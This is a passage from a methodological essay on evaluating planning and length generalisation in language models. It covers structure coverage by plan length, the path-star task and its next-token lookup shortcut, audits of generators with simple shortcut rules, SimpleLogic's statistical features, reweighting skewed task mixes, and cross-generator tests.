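A total count can hide a lack of variety at particular lengths, so make a separate count for each plan length. Compare three simple generators:

| Generator | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star with two equal arms | 1 shape | 1 shape | 1 shape |
| Correct path, plus one wrong branch at the start that is no longer than the path | 4 | 8 | 16 |
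| Correct path, with or without a one-step dead end at each node before the goal | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |

With 1,000 random instances per length, the third generator would cover all its four-step shapes and about 98% of its eight-step shapes, but at most 1.5% of its sixteen-step shapes. No practical test could include every shape at long lengths.

A better approach is to record how many instances at each length contain each structure from the earlier table, and how many distinct shapes those instances have. A count of zero means the test leaves out that structure at that length. For example, if merging branches appear in the five-step problems but not in the fifty-step ones, the test doesn't measure performance on long plans with merging branches.

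### Holding out structures as well as lengths

Researchers can find out whether a skill transfers to new structures by leaving some structures out of training entirely. They then test the model on all four combinations of familiar or new structures with familiar or new lengths.

Researchers outside planning have made this distinction before. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. The usual split into training and test data measured how well the systems handled rewordings, but only partly measured how well they handled new queries, so the paper proposed a second split to measure this.

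Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, ran all four combinations on strings of nested brackets, which can be read as trees. The model had to output the path to the deepest point. They trained it on strings of 32 bracket pairs with a depth of 16:

| | Depth used in training | New depths |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs used in training | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| New numbers of pairs | 34.9% | 0.2% |

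Valle and Reid call the number of pairs "length" and the depth "structure". But the answer in this task is a path whose length equals the depth. In planning terms, the number of pairs is closer to the number of objects, and depth is closer to plan length. The collapse at new depths could therefore be a failure to produce answers of an unfamiliar length. Evaluators should say exactly which feature they held out, because labels such as "structure" vary between studies.

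Valle and Reid trained models on many depths and tested them on depths held out of training. Accuracy was 93.6% when the held-out depths were a random selection, but 50.9% when they were the greatest depths. A random selection mostly tests whether a model can handle depths between those it has seen, so testing a claim about longer plans requires holding out the longest ones.

Interpreting a low score on new structures also requires checking how varied the training structures were. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) revisits tests in which models did much worse on new sentence structures than on new words. The gap arose mostly because the training data had less variety in the relevant structures than in the words. When the training structures were more varied, models did not do significantly worse on new structures than on new words.

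### What one structure can support

Suppose a model trained on stars with two equal arms and up to ten steps solves such stars with fifty steps, and the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts. This shows real length generalisation on these stars, but it does not show that the model can plan fifty steps ahead on other structures.

A failure, like a success, applies only to the kinds of structure tested. A model that fails on a benchmark's fifty-step problems may still solve fifty-step problems with a different structure. The headline result should therefore give the structure as well as the plan length. The same applies to a cyber benchmark built on one fixed network template, even if its generator can supply many machine names and addresses.

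## Finding shortcuts that replace planning

Even a generator with plenty of different structures can produce problems that a model solves without planning. The shortcut can lie in the problems or in the way the model learns from them:

- An instance shortcut is a surface cue in the problem, such as the order of the edges, that gives away the answer. The model can use it in training and in the test alike.
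- A training shortcut comes from showing the model part of the correct answer while it learns. If each step is easy to read off from the step before, the model can fit its training data without learning to plan. In the test it has to produce the earlier steps itself, and the shortcut no longer helps.

An instance shortcut raises the score for as long as the cue is present, so the model looks like a better planner than it is. A training shortcut can instead lower the score, even on problems just like the training ones, which makes the network look less capable than it is.

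### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrate the training shortcut on star graphs. Their task, now known as the path-star task, is to write out the whole path from start to goal. Here is a small example with start 7 and goal 1:

```
7 → 2 → 9 → 4 → 1
7 → 8 → 3 → 6 → 5
```

The prompt lists the eight edges in random order, and the answer is 7, 2, 9, 4, 1. Language models usually learn such answers by next-token prediction with teacher forcing. At each position, the model receives the true answer so far and learns to predict what comes next:

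| Answer so far | Next node | What the prediction takes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | Work out which arm ends at 1 |
| 7, 2 | 9 | Look up the edge that starts at 2 |
| 7, 2, 9 | 4 | Look up the edge that starts at 9 |
| 7, 2, 9, 4 | 1 | Look up the edge that starts at 4, or copy the goal |

Only one of the four predictions trains the model to plan. If the arms were 50 steps long, it would be one in 50, so training on longer plans adds lookups but no more practice at choosing an arm.

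Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from his trainer. Once a model has learned the lookup, it has only the first node left to learn from, which is hard. The easiest way to find that node is to trace the arm backwards from the goal, from 1 to 4 to 9 to 2. But a model that gets only two of those three steps right still predicts the wrong node, so training doesn't reward partial progress.

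A model that had to find each lookup among five candidate operations would have 5³ = 125 combinations to try for this star and about 1.9 × 10¹³ for arms of 20 steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search is far smaller for a model already inclined to repeat one operation. In *The Belief State Transformer*, Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) make the argument more formal by proving that once the lookup is perfect, learning the first step is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones), which gradient-based training is notoriously poor at.

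### Failure on familiar problems

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 stars of a single shape and tested it on new stars of the same shape, with node names drawn from 100. These are their results for GPT-2 Large, an older pretrained language model, in per cent:

| Star | Guessing | Standard training | First step only | Follows a random first step | No answer shown | Reversed answer |
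|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 4 steps | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 19 steps | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 4 steps | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 4 steps | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 4 steps | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Models trained the standard way never did better than guessing an arm. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which has a different architecture, did no better.

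The "random first step" column tests directly for the shortcut. Given a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its tip, wherever it led. (With 20 arms, the models struggled to fit even the training data.) In a separate test, the small transformer received the correct first step, and its accuracy hardly fell even on paths of 40 nodes, so the models' difficulty was in choosing a path rather than following it.

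The lookups hurt training by leaving the model with only the first step to learn from. They do not interfere with learning that step, since training on it alone also failed.

The last two columns show results for the same networks trained differently. In the first, dummy tokens replace the revealed answer, so the model has to work out the whole path from the graph. GPT-2 Large solved three of the five stars, while the small transformer solved only the easiest and Mamba solved none. In the last column, the model writes the path from goal to start. Success here is weaker evidence of planning, because working backwards on a star involves no choices.

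An evaluator who saw only the standard column might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 Large cannot find a four-step path. The usual check for unfamiliar test problems would not reveal the mistake, because the test stars match the training stars in shape and length. Fine-tuning any model on solved plans to find out what it can do carries the same risk.

### Is the lookup to blame?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the path-star task is hard because it contains no easier version of itself. Every training example demands the full backward trace, and none demands half of it. Frydenlund trained small transformers on stars with up to five arms and confirmed that the standard recipe fails on as few as nine nodes. Several modest changes then made small stars learnable:

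- hiding or replacing some of the revealed answer nodes
- naming a random node on the path as the target, instead of always the tip
- mixing arms of different lengths in training
- training on a certain kind of tree and testing on stars

The models learned the task when Frydenlund changed the target or mixed the lengths, even though both changes leave the lookup available. This is good evidence that blocking the lookup is unnecessary so long as training includes easier subproblems. It also fits the success of Saparov and colleagues, whose training graphs varied in both structure and lookahead. But none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the arms grew longer or more numerous.

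In one of Frydenlund's failed attempts, the models had to list the first node of each arm together with its last before giving the path. They learned to find the first nodes, find the last nodes and sort them, but could not match them up, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Matching them requires following a chain through a shuffled list, but not choosing between arms. The reasoning models also failed at following chains on DeepRD's chain graphs. Frydenlund concludes that reconstructing the arm is the hard part, and advises against using path-star results to rank planning methods.

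*The Depth Ceiling* reports a similar gap between finding a method and using it. Each model trained on a single arm length and had to name the first node without writing out any reasoning. A small transformer learned three-step arms but not four-step ones. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B learned up to five steps, and no model trained on six did better than guessing. Yet models trained on five steps scored above chance on six, seven and eight. Models trained to write out the backward trace first could solve twenty-step stars after 20 training updates. Chance-level scores after training on six-step stars therefore show that training failed to find a method, not that the network was unable to run one.

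### Looking further ahead in training

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, although the model still generates one token at a time when tested. On star graphs with two four-step arms, Huang, Zhou and colleagues found that training a model to predict just two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, whereas next-token training had not risen above chance.

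The binary-tree experiments test whether multi-token prediction helps only by stopping the model from looking up the next node from the previous one. These trees branch at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training did better on them than on star graphs, but multi-token prediction still did better than next-token training in most settings, so blocking the lookup can't be its only advantage.

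The tree removes the lookup, but it also supplies easier subproblems. On a five-step path through a tree, the first choice requires the model to look five steps ahead, the second four, and so on down to one. Either change could explain why next-token training began to work, so the tree does not settle Frydenlund's disagreement with Bachmann and Nagarajan.

Predicting several tokens ahead also helps on some tasks that aren't about graphs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on 3-SAT, where the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Next-token training reached 10%, and predicting seven tokens ahead reached 87%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, next-token training reached 60% and predicting several tokens ahead reached 65%.

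In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on star graphs with five arms of four steps, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly.

Other methods change what the model has to store. Hu and colleagues encouraged their model to form a belief state, which is a summary of everything read so far that is sufficient to predict what follows. They added a second network that reads the answer backwards from its end, and trained the model to predict both the token after the part already written and the token before the part still to come. During testing, the second network receives no input. The model solved all three star sizes they tried, including a star with two arms of 19 steps. It fell back to guessing without the backward network or the backward prediction.

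Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead train a model to predict its own next internal state. Their model solved close to 100% of stars with two, five and seven arms, while the belief-state model began to fail on the seven-arm stars. Results on the same star are comparable only if the data settings match. Hu and colleagues had used 50 node names and fresh graphs throughout training, while Teoh and colleagues returned to the original 100 names and fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Frydenlund found that random targets worked well with fresh graphs and small sets of names, but worked in only 3 of 20 runs under settings close to the original.

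After these replies, it is no longer tenable that next-token training cannot produce a model that solves the path-star task. Some narrower objections remain:

- Standard training still stays at chance when all the training plans have the same length and need more than a few steps of lookahead.
- The known remedies within next-token training weaken as graphs grow.
- Training that looks further ahead often learns the same task from less data.

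Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends beyond such puzzles to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure to be weaker, or absent, in more complex tasks.

An evaluator who trains models can take a few precautions with little effort. They can score steps that require a choice separately from steps that only require a lookup, and supply a wrong first step to see whether the model follows it anyway. If the model scores at chance, they can train it again on mixed lengths before attributing the failure to the network.

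### Auditing the problems themselves

The path-star task avoids instance shortcuts much better, because neither an arm's length nor the number of edges at a node reveals which arm is correct. But small design choices can easily reintroduce them. With two-step arms, the answer is the node with an edge to the goal, so *The Depth Ceiling* leaves such stars out. Frydenlund describes an earlier set-up that listed each arm's edges together and in order, which let a model find the correct first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal.

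An audit replaces the model with rules too simple to plan, and records how often they succeed:

| Rule | Which move it picks | Likely cause of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any available move | Some instances have only one real option |
| Greedy choice | The move that seems to bring the goal closest | Correct plans rarely have to move away from the goal |
| First-listed edge | The move listed first in the prompt (also try the last, and a fixed distance from the goal) | The generator writes the correct route first, or shuffles badly |
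| Node degree | The neighbour with the most edges (also try the fewest) | Wrong branches are sparser or denser than the route |
| Partial-input classifier | Whatever a small trained model predicts from an incomplete prompt | A cue that the designer has not thought of |

The classifier's input should leave out something that a planner would need. Without the goal, for example, no method should beat 1/B on a star with B equal arms. Another useful version keeps only the edges at the start. The classifier's training instances should not appear in the test. A low score does not rule out a shortcut, because a small classifier can miss a cue that a large model would find.

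Evaluators should test each shortcut rule at every plan length. If a rule's accuracy stays high as plans grow, a model that uses it can appear to have learned planning that generalises to longer plans. If the rule's accuracy starts high and then falls, the accuracy of a model that relies on it will fall too, and the drop may look like a limit on planning.

When many rules are tested at many lengths, a few will beat guessing by luck. *The Depth Ceiling* counts a result only if guessing would produce it less than once in 100,000 tests. On 1,000 instances with two options each, that requires a score of about 57%. Instances are easy to generate, so researchers can also retest a suspicious result on a fresh sample.

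### A greedy rule that never gets worse

Suppose a generator draws street maps for a courier. At every junction on the route, the courier can take either the correct street, which eventually reaches the delivery address, or a dead end three blocks long. In 90% of the maps, the correct street always brings the courier closer to the address. Each of the other maps contains one trap, a junction where the dead end leads closer to the address and the correct street leads away from it.

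As in the earlier graph with a short wrong branch, the first junction of a long route has a lookahead of 4, so on paper the maps require search. The audit gives these scores for complete routes:

| Rule | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random street at each junction | 3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| First-listed street, after shuffling | 3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
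| Street that leads closer to the address | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Street whose next corner has more exits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The greedy rule fails only on maps with a trap, and these maps are equally common at every route length. A model that had learned only this rule would score 90% on both five-step and fifty-step routes, which would look like excellent length generalisation.

Scoring only the first move would make things worse, because the greedy rule would appear to improve with length. If the trap is equally likely at any junction before the last, the rule gets the first move right in 97.5% of five-step maps and 99.8% of fifty-step maps.

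The last row of the table shows a flaw the designer may not have suspected. Each junction on the route has two exits, while the first corner of a dead end has only one. A rule that counts exits, and moves to the address when it is next door, therefore solves even the maps with traps. Adding an exit to the first corner of each dead end would defeat this rule, but one that counted exits two corners ahead might still work. It is safer to build the wrong branches by the same procedure as the correct route, then run the audit again.

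The greedy cue is harder to remove, since real routes mostly lead towards their destination. Instead, the generator can put a trap in half the maps at each length, and the evaluator can report scores for the two halves separately. The greedy rule then scores 100% on the plain maps and 0% on the maps with a trap. A model that scores 95% on plain fifty-step maps and 10% on those with a trap is mostly following the greedy rule, but a reader who saw only its 52.5% average might think it can plan about half the routes.

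## Correcting a skewed mix of task features

In the courier example, traps are equally common on short and long routes. Suppose instead that 10% of the five-step maps contain a trap but only 2% of the fifty-step maps do. The greedy rule would then score 90% on short routes and 98% on long ones. A model that relied on it would seem to plan better as routes grew, but only because traps became rarer.

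Sampling tasks "at random" does not prevent this. There are many ways to sample at random, and each produces its own mix.

### What random sampling leaves open

In blocksworld, a standard planning domain, the solver rearranges towers of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. An obvious way to make a starting position is to take the blocks in random order and put each one on the table or on top of a tower, with equal chances for every available spot. Slaney and Thiébaux (2001), in *Blocks World Revisited*, point out that this does not make all positions equally likely. With three blocks there are only 13 positions, so the difference is easy to calculate:

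| Type of position | How many | Share when placing block by block | Share if all 13 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single blocks | 1 | 17% | 8% |
| A tower of two and a single block | 6 | 58% | 46% |
| One tower of three | 6 | 25% | 46% |

Placing blocks one at a time produces the tall tower about half as often as uniform sampling would. Slaney and Thiébaux correct this by weighting each choice according to the number of complete positions it can still lead to. *pddl generators*, a collection of programs that generate planning tasks, uses their sampler for blocksworld.

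Uniform sampling does not produce the hardest problems. With 100 blocks, the shortest plan is hardest to find when there are about 14 towers, but most uniformly sampled positions have around 10. By a rough calculation, placing blocks one at a time gives 13 or 14 towers, so it would produce a harder test even though it does not make every position equally likely. An evaluator may have good reasons to prefer a mix other than the uniform one.

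Uniform sampling fails badly when the number of possible problems grows quickly with their size. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case. Its SimpleLogic problems consist of facts ("Alice is tender"), rules ("if tender, then homely") and a query ("is Alice dull?"). The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. A problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives, called predicates, and has at most four rules per predicate. Each rule has one to three conditions.

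If a program picks uniformly from all such problems, over 99.99% of its picks have 30 predicates and 120 rules, the maximum of both. With 30 predicates, 122,670 different rules are possible, so adding a 120th rule to a list of 119 multiplies the number of possible lists by more than 100,000. A test set of a few thousand problems would probably contain only problems of the maximum size.

### The SimpleLogic experiment

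Zhang and colleagues avoided this with two other samplers, both of which can produce every SimpleLogic problem:

- Rule-priority sampling first draws the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, each evenly across its range. It then fills in random facts and rules, picks a query and works out the answer by forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions are already proven until nothing new follows.
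- Label-priority sampling starts from the answers. It marks each predicate true or false at random, arranges the predicates in layers, and then adds facts and rules that agree with the marks.

Each sampler generated 80,000 problems at every reasoning depth from 0 to 6. The depth of a true query is the number of steps in its shallowest proof. For a false query, it is how far back a solver may have to trace before every attempted proof fails.

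They trained BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, on each set. The scores say little about today's models, but the design of the experiment is still useful. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every SimpleLogic problem up to depth 10, which shows that the network was large enough for the task. These are the accuracies of the trained models, in per cent:

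| Training | Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
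| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The model in the second row could not handle deep problems whose mix of features differed from its training data. The row alone might suggest that the model cannot reason beyond four steps, but it had trained on as many problems of depth 6 as of depth 0, and it solved 95.5% of the depth-6 problems from the sampler used for its training data.

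In the third row, accuracy falls to 53.0% at depth 2 and then rises to 69.2% at depth 6. An evaluator who plotted only depths 2 to 6 might conclude that the model reasons better over longer chains. The cause of the rise is uncertain. The share of queries whose answer is true may change with depth, and a model that favours one answer would then gain or lose accuracy without reasoning any differently. Scoring true and false queries separately would test this.

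Training on both samplers together brought accuracy back to between 95.6% and 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues then altered label-priority sampling slightly so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs. On this set, LP*, the same model scored 55.2% at depth 6. Extra proofs should not lower the accuracy of a solver that applies the rules correctly, so the model had probably learned something narrower.

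### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a fact or a rule can never make a provable query unprovable, so with the same predicates and facts, a query is more likely to be true when there are more rules. In the rule-priority data, the answer is "true" for 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A model could get more than 90% of the 80-rule problems right by counting the rules, without applying any of them.

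Zhang and colleagues call a property a statistical feature if it correlates strongly with the answer. This feature comes from logic itself rather than from a careless design choice, and they found it under rule-priority, label-priority and uniform sampling. The strength of the correlation differs between samplers, so a model that relies on it can do well on data from one sampler and badly on data from another.

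To remove the feature, they discarded surplus true problems (or surplus false ones) until half the problems at each number of rules were true. They also kept the overall mix of rule counts and the size of the dataset unchanged, which makes the procedure expensive. If a share p of the problems with a given feature value has the more common answer, only 2(1 − p) of them survive. The number of problems to generate for each one kept is therefore:

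```
k = 1 / (2 × (1 − p))
```

Balancing the counts up to 80 rules, which covers 90% of the data, meant generating 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000. Going up to 110 rules would have taken about 56 million. At depth 6, the results were:

| Training | Rule-priority test | Balanced test | Label-priority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |

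The model trained on the original data lost 7.2 points when the number of rules stopped being informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole loss to the model's use of that feature. But the model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test, so that test is probably a little harder for other reasons. The last column gives better evidence. Balancing a single feature in the training data added almost 11 points on a sampler that wasn't used in training.

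Even so, 68.1% is a long way from the 99.0% that a model trained on label-priority data achieves there. Other features remain. More facts make a query more likely to be true, and longer rules make it less likely, because every condition has to hold. Removing several features together is much harder than removing one, because in combination they predict the answer more strongly:

| Rule-priority problems with | Answer "true" | Problems to generate per problem kept |
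|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average rule length of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

The average counts the predicates on both sides of a rule and treats a fact as a rule of length one. These figures are lower bounds, since other combinations may be even more skewed. An evaluator can also balance only the features that someone has thought of.

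Asking several questions about the same problem avoids part of this drawback. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) uses a modified label-priority sampler and keeps the numbers of true, false and unknown statements similar within each set of facts and rules. Statements about the same set share its number of facts, number of rules and average rule length, so none of these can predict which statement is true. The same applies to any other count taken over the whole set, even one that nobody has listed. Features of the individual statement, such as how many rules lead to it, can still predict its label.

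The same idea works for plan length. A generator can build one large graph and place goals at 5, 20 and 50 steps from the start. The prompts then differ only in the goal, which rules out prompt length, number of nodes and overall branching as explanations for a fall in accuracy. The evaluator still has to record the lookahead for each goal. Because the questions share a graph, the evaluator also has to treat their results as related when calculating uncertainty.

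### When the mix changes with length

A test that asks for a plan has no true-or-false label to predict, but its features still affect how hard each task is. Imagine a benchmark of warehouse tasks. In the easy ones, the robot can deliver the parcels in any order, while in the hard ones a parcel in the wrong place blocks the way to others. The generator checks every task with a solver and throws away those that take the solver more than ten seconds. At 12 steps, few of the hard tasks survive:

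| | Share at 4 steps | Solved at 4 steps | Share at 12 steps | Solved at 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 50% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| All tasks, as generated | | 77.5% | | 86% |
| All tasks, in equal shares | | 77.5% | | 50% |

As generated, accuracy appears to rise from 77.5% to 86%. But the model does worse on both kinds of task at 12 steps, and much worse on the hard ones. Reweighting gives each kind the same share at every length:

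```
reweighted accuracy = 0.5 × (accuracy on easy) + 0.5 × (accuracy on hard)
at 12 steps         = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%
```

Giving easy and hard tasks equal shares is a choice. If 80% of real warehouse tasks are easy, weighting the scores to match gives a fall in accuracy from 88% to 74%. Accuracy drops by 5 points on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, so any fixed mix would give a fall between those two figures. It is best to report the scores separately so that readers can apply their own weights.

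A real case comes from *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis* (Shin, Kant and colleagues, 2019), which studied Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. A model saw five pairs of grids and had to write a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It scored 73.52% on the usual test set, but 27.9% when the researchers kept the programs and drew new grids with evenly spread sizes, walls and markers.

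They also tested it on simple programs made only of actions, without loops or conditions. Accuracy rose with length, although longer programs should be harder to infer. Shin and colleagues noticed that every program in the original data had at least two actions, at least one of which was a move. Karel has five actions, so a random program of L actions includes a move with probability 1 − 0.8ᴸ. This share closely tracks the accuracy:

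| Actions in the program | Programs with at least one move | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 6 | 74% | 67% |
| 8 | 83% | 73% |

The model seems to have solved most programs that resembled its training data and few others, and longer programs seem to have resembled it more often. Some other difference must matter too, because accuracy rose by only 4 to 12 points when Shin and colleagues added 20,000 action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20 to the training data. If the missing moves had been the whole explanation, the short programs should have improved far more. The close match may be partly a coincidence.

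The mix of task features can also shift without any filtering. In an efficient blocksworld plan, no block moves more than twice and each move takes two actions, picking the block up and putting it down, so a 39-action plan needs at least ten blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses problems with 3 to 12 blocks and keeps the distribution of plan lengths the same in training and testing. Matching the distributions is sensible, but it cannot separate the effect of plan length from that of the number of blocks. Hand-built suites have a similar problem when their longest tasks come from a different source than their shortest.

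### Remedies and their costs

Suppose the warehouse generator has produced 1,000 tasks at each length in the proportions above. The evaluator could do any of the following:

| Remedy | What it means here | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Require 500 easy and 500 hard tasks at each length | About 10,000 tasks to generate at 12 steps |
| Matching | Pair each long task with a short one of the same kind | 450 tasks at each length go unused |
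| Reweighting | Count each kind as half the score | At 12 steps, only as precise as about 190 evenly split tasks |
| Rejection sampling | Keep every hard task and one in 19 easy ones at 12 steps | About 10,000 tasks to generate for every 1,000 kept |
| Cross-generator test | Run the model on tasks from a different sampler | Writing and checking a second sampler |

Quotas are the best choice when the designer can build rare tasks deliberately, as Saparov and colleagues' balanced generator did for deep searches, which random edges hardly ever produce. The number of tasks needed grows quickly as features are added. Five features with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so 20 tasks per combination would take more than 20,000 tasks at every length. Some quotas are also impossible to fill. *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 40,000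 blocksworld samples with 3 to 7 blocks, and notes that the simpler combinations run out. Equal quotas would require 8,000 samples per size, but there are only 156 different pairs of start and goal with three blocks, and 5,256 with four.

Matching compares tasks that have the same features but different lengths, so it can only use tasks whose features appear at both lengths. In the warehouse set, it leaves 500 easy pairs and 50 hard ones, on which accuracy falls from 92% to 83%. This comparison is fair for a mostly easy mix but reveals little about hard tasks. A reader who did not know the mix could mistake the result for a mild decline overall.

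Reweighting needs no new tasks, so an evaluator can apply it to existing results. The reweighted score is less precise, however, because the 50 hard tasks determine half of it. If the model solves five of them, its true success rate on hard tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. Reweighting also cannot supply a score for a kind of task that is missing at some length, or correct for differences within a category. The hard 12-step tasks that met the ten-second limit are probably easier than those the generator discarded, so even the reweighted 50% may be too high.

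Rejection sampling filters the generator's output. Shin and colleagues' version is useful when the generator has no setting that controls the feature. It keeps each task with this probability, where p is the share of tasks that have the same feature value and p_min is the share of the rarest value:

```
probability of keeping a task = (p_min + ε) / (p + ε)
```

If ε is zero, the result is an even mix. A larger ε makes the procedure faster and the mix less even. For 1,000 warehouse tasks of 12 steps, the trade-off is:

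| ε | Tasks to generate | Hard tasks in the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.025 | 8,125 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 5,385 | 27% |

Shin and colleagues evened out the training data for a small arithmetic task one feature at a time, using ε = 0.025. Accuracy on a mixture of four generators rose by 1 to 7 points, depending on the feature.

Evening out the wrong feature may not help much. On 36 Karel exercises written for students, Shin and colleagues' original model solved 4, and a model trained on more even grids solved 7. Many of the exercises supplied only one example instead of five. When training also varied the number of examples, the two models solved 12 and 11, so the number of examples mattered more than the grids. Shin and colleagues say that having to pick features by hand is a core limitation of their method. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution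 for Neural Program Synthesis*, found the same weakness in other program-synthesis systems, judged the existing corrections insufficient, and proposed an adversarial method to control the bias.

### Testing on a second generator

A cross-generator test draws problems for the same task with a different sampling method, so it can expose a feature that nobody has listed. The two samplers should differ in how they build a problem, as rule-priority and label-priority sampling do, and not just in the random seed or the node names.

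Symbolic integration is a clear example because there are two natural ways to generate problems. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used both to train transformers. The forward method writes a random function and asks a computer algebra system to integrate it. The backward method writes a random function and differentiates it, so the original function is the answer. The backward method produced longer problems (an average of 70 tokens, compared with 19), while the forward method produced longer answers (an average of 50 tokens, compared with 21).

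A model trained on forward data scored 17.2% on backward problems, and one trained on backward data scored 27.5% on forward problems. The latter score rose to 56.1% when Lample and Charton added training data from a third generator, based on integration by parts. Adding the forward data as well raised it to 94.3%, but the forward problems were then no longer a cross-generator test. As with LP*, testing a model trained on every available sampler requires a new one. The three generators may also share gaps. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) reports that all of them produce many similar integrands.

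A lower score on the second generator does not by itself show that the model relies on a shortcut, because the new problems may simply be harder. Two checks help to separate these explanations:

- Reweight both sets to the same mix of known features, such as lookahead and branching. If most of the gap disappears, those features account for it.
- Train a model of the same design on the second generator. In the SimpleLogic experiment, BERT reached 99.0% on label-priority problems of depth 6 after training on that sampler, so the 57.3% from rule-priority training was not due to the problems being too hard for BERT.

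The evaluator cannot run the second check on a commercial model they cannot train, but they can compare its scores on the two generators' problems at each plan length. A constant gap suggests that one set is harder at every length. If the gap widens as plans grow, the original length curve depended on its generator, and the evaluator should publish both curves.

For some tasks, no fast generator can cover every case. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves this for NP-hard yes/no problems, a class for which no fast general method is known. The proof assumes that NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe, which would mean that some "no" answers have no short proof that a computer can check quickly.

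The argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a fast generator could produce every "no" instance with its correct label. The random numbers it used for an instance would then be a short proof of the answer, because anyone could rerun the generator with them and get the same instance and its "no" label. Every "no" instance would have such a proof, which contradicts the assumption. A fast generator must therefore miss some instances, and Yehuda and colleagues show that the ones it produces form an easier problem.

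They also trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query always contain those of another. It was 94.2% accurate on new problems from the generator that had supplied its training data, but much less accurate on two sets that a slow, exact solver had labelled. One of these sets contained all 537 million pairs of small queries.

The theorem does not cover path-finding or SimpleLogic, which have fast exact algorithms, so it cannot explain BERT's failures. It also does not rule out a complete generator for tests in which every task has a reasonably short plan, since the plan proves that the task is solvable. It matters for tests of whether a hard planning problem has no plan, or whether a given plan is the shortest. Training may need millions of examples, but a test can use just a few thousand, so evaluators can often label random instances with a slow solver. If the solver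 runs out of time on some of them, the evaluator should report how many at each length, because leaving them out skews the mix in the same way as the warehouse generator's ten-second limit.

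## Training on short plans and testing on long ones

Researchers who can train models can test length generalisation directly by training a model on plans up to some maximum length, called the cap, and then testing it on longer ones. Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads of up to 12 and found that success ended at 14. A fall in accuracy beyond the cap is easy to measure but harder to explain, because longer plans can also include unfamiliar names, positions and numbers of objects.

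### The strict experiment

Take routes through a graph in which every node before the goal has a side branch, a dead end three nodes long. A strict experiment could go like this:

1. Put 250 nodes in every graph, using unreachable ones to make up the number when the route is short.
2. Train on routes of 5 to 20 steps.
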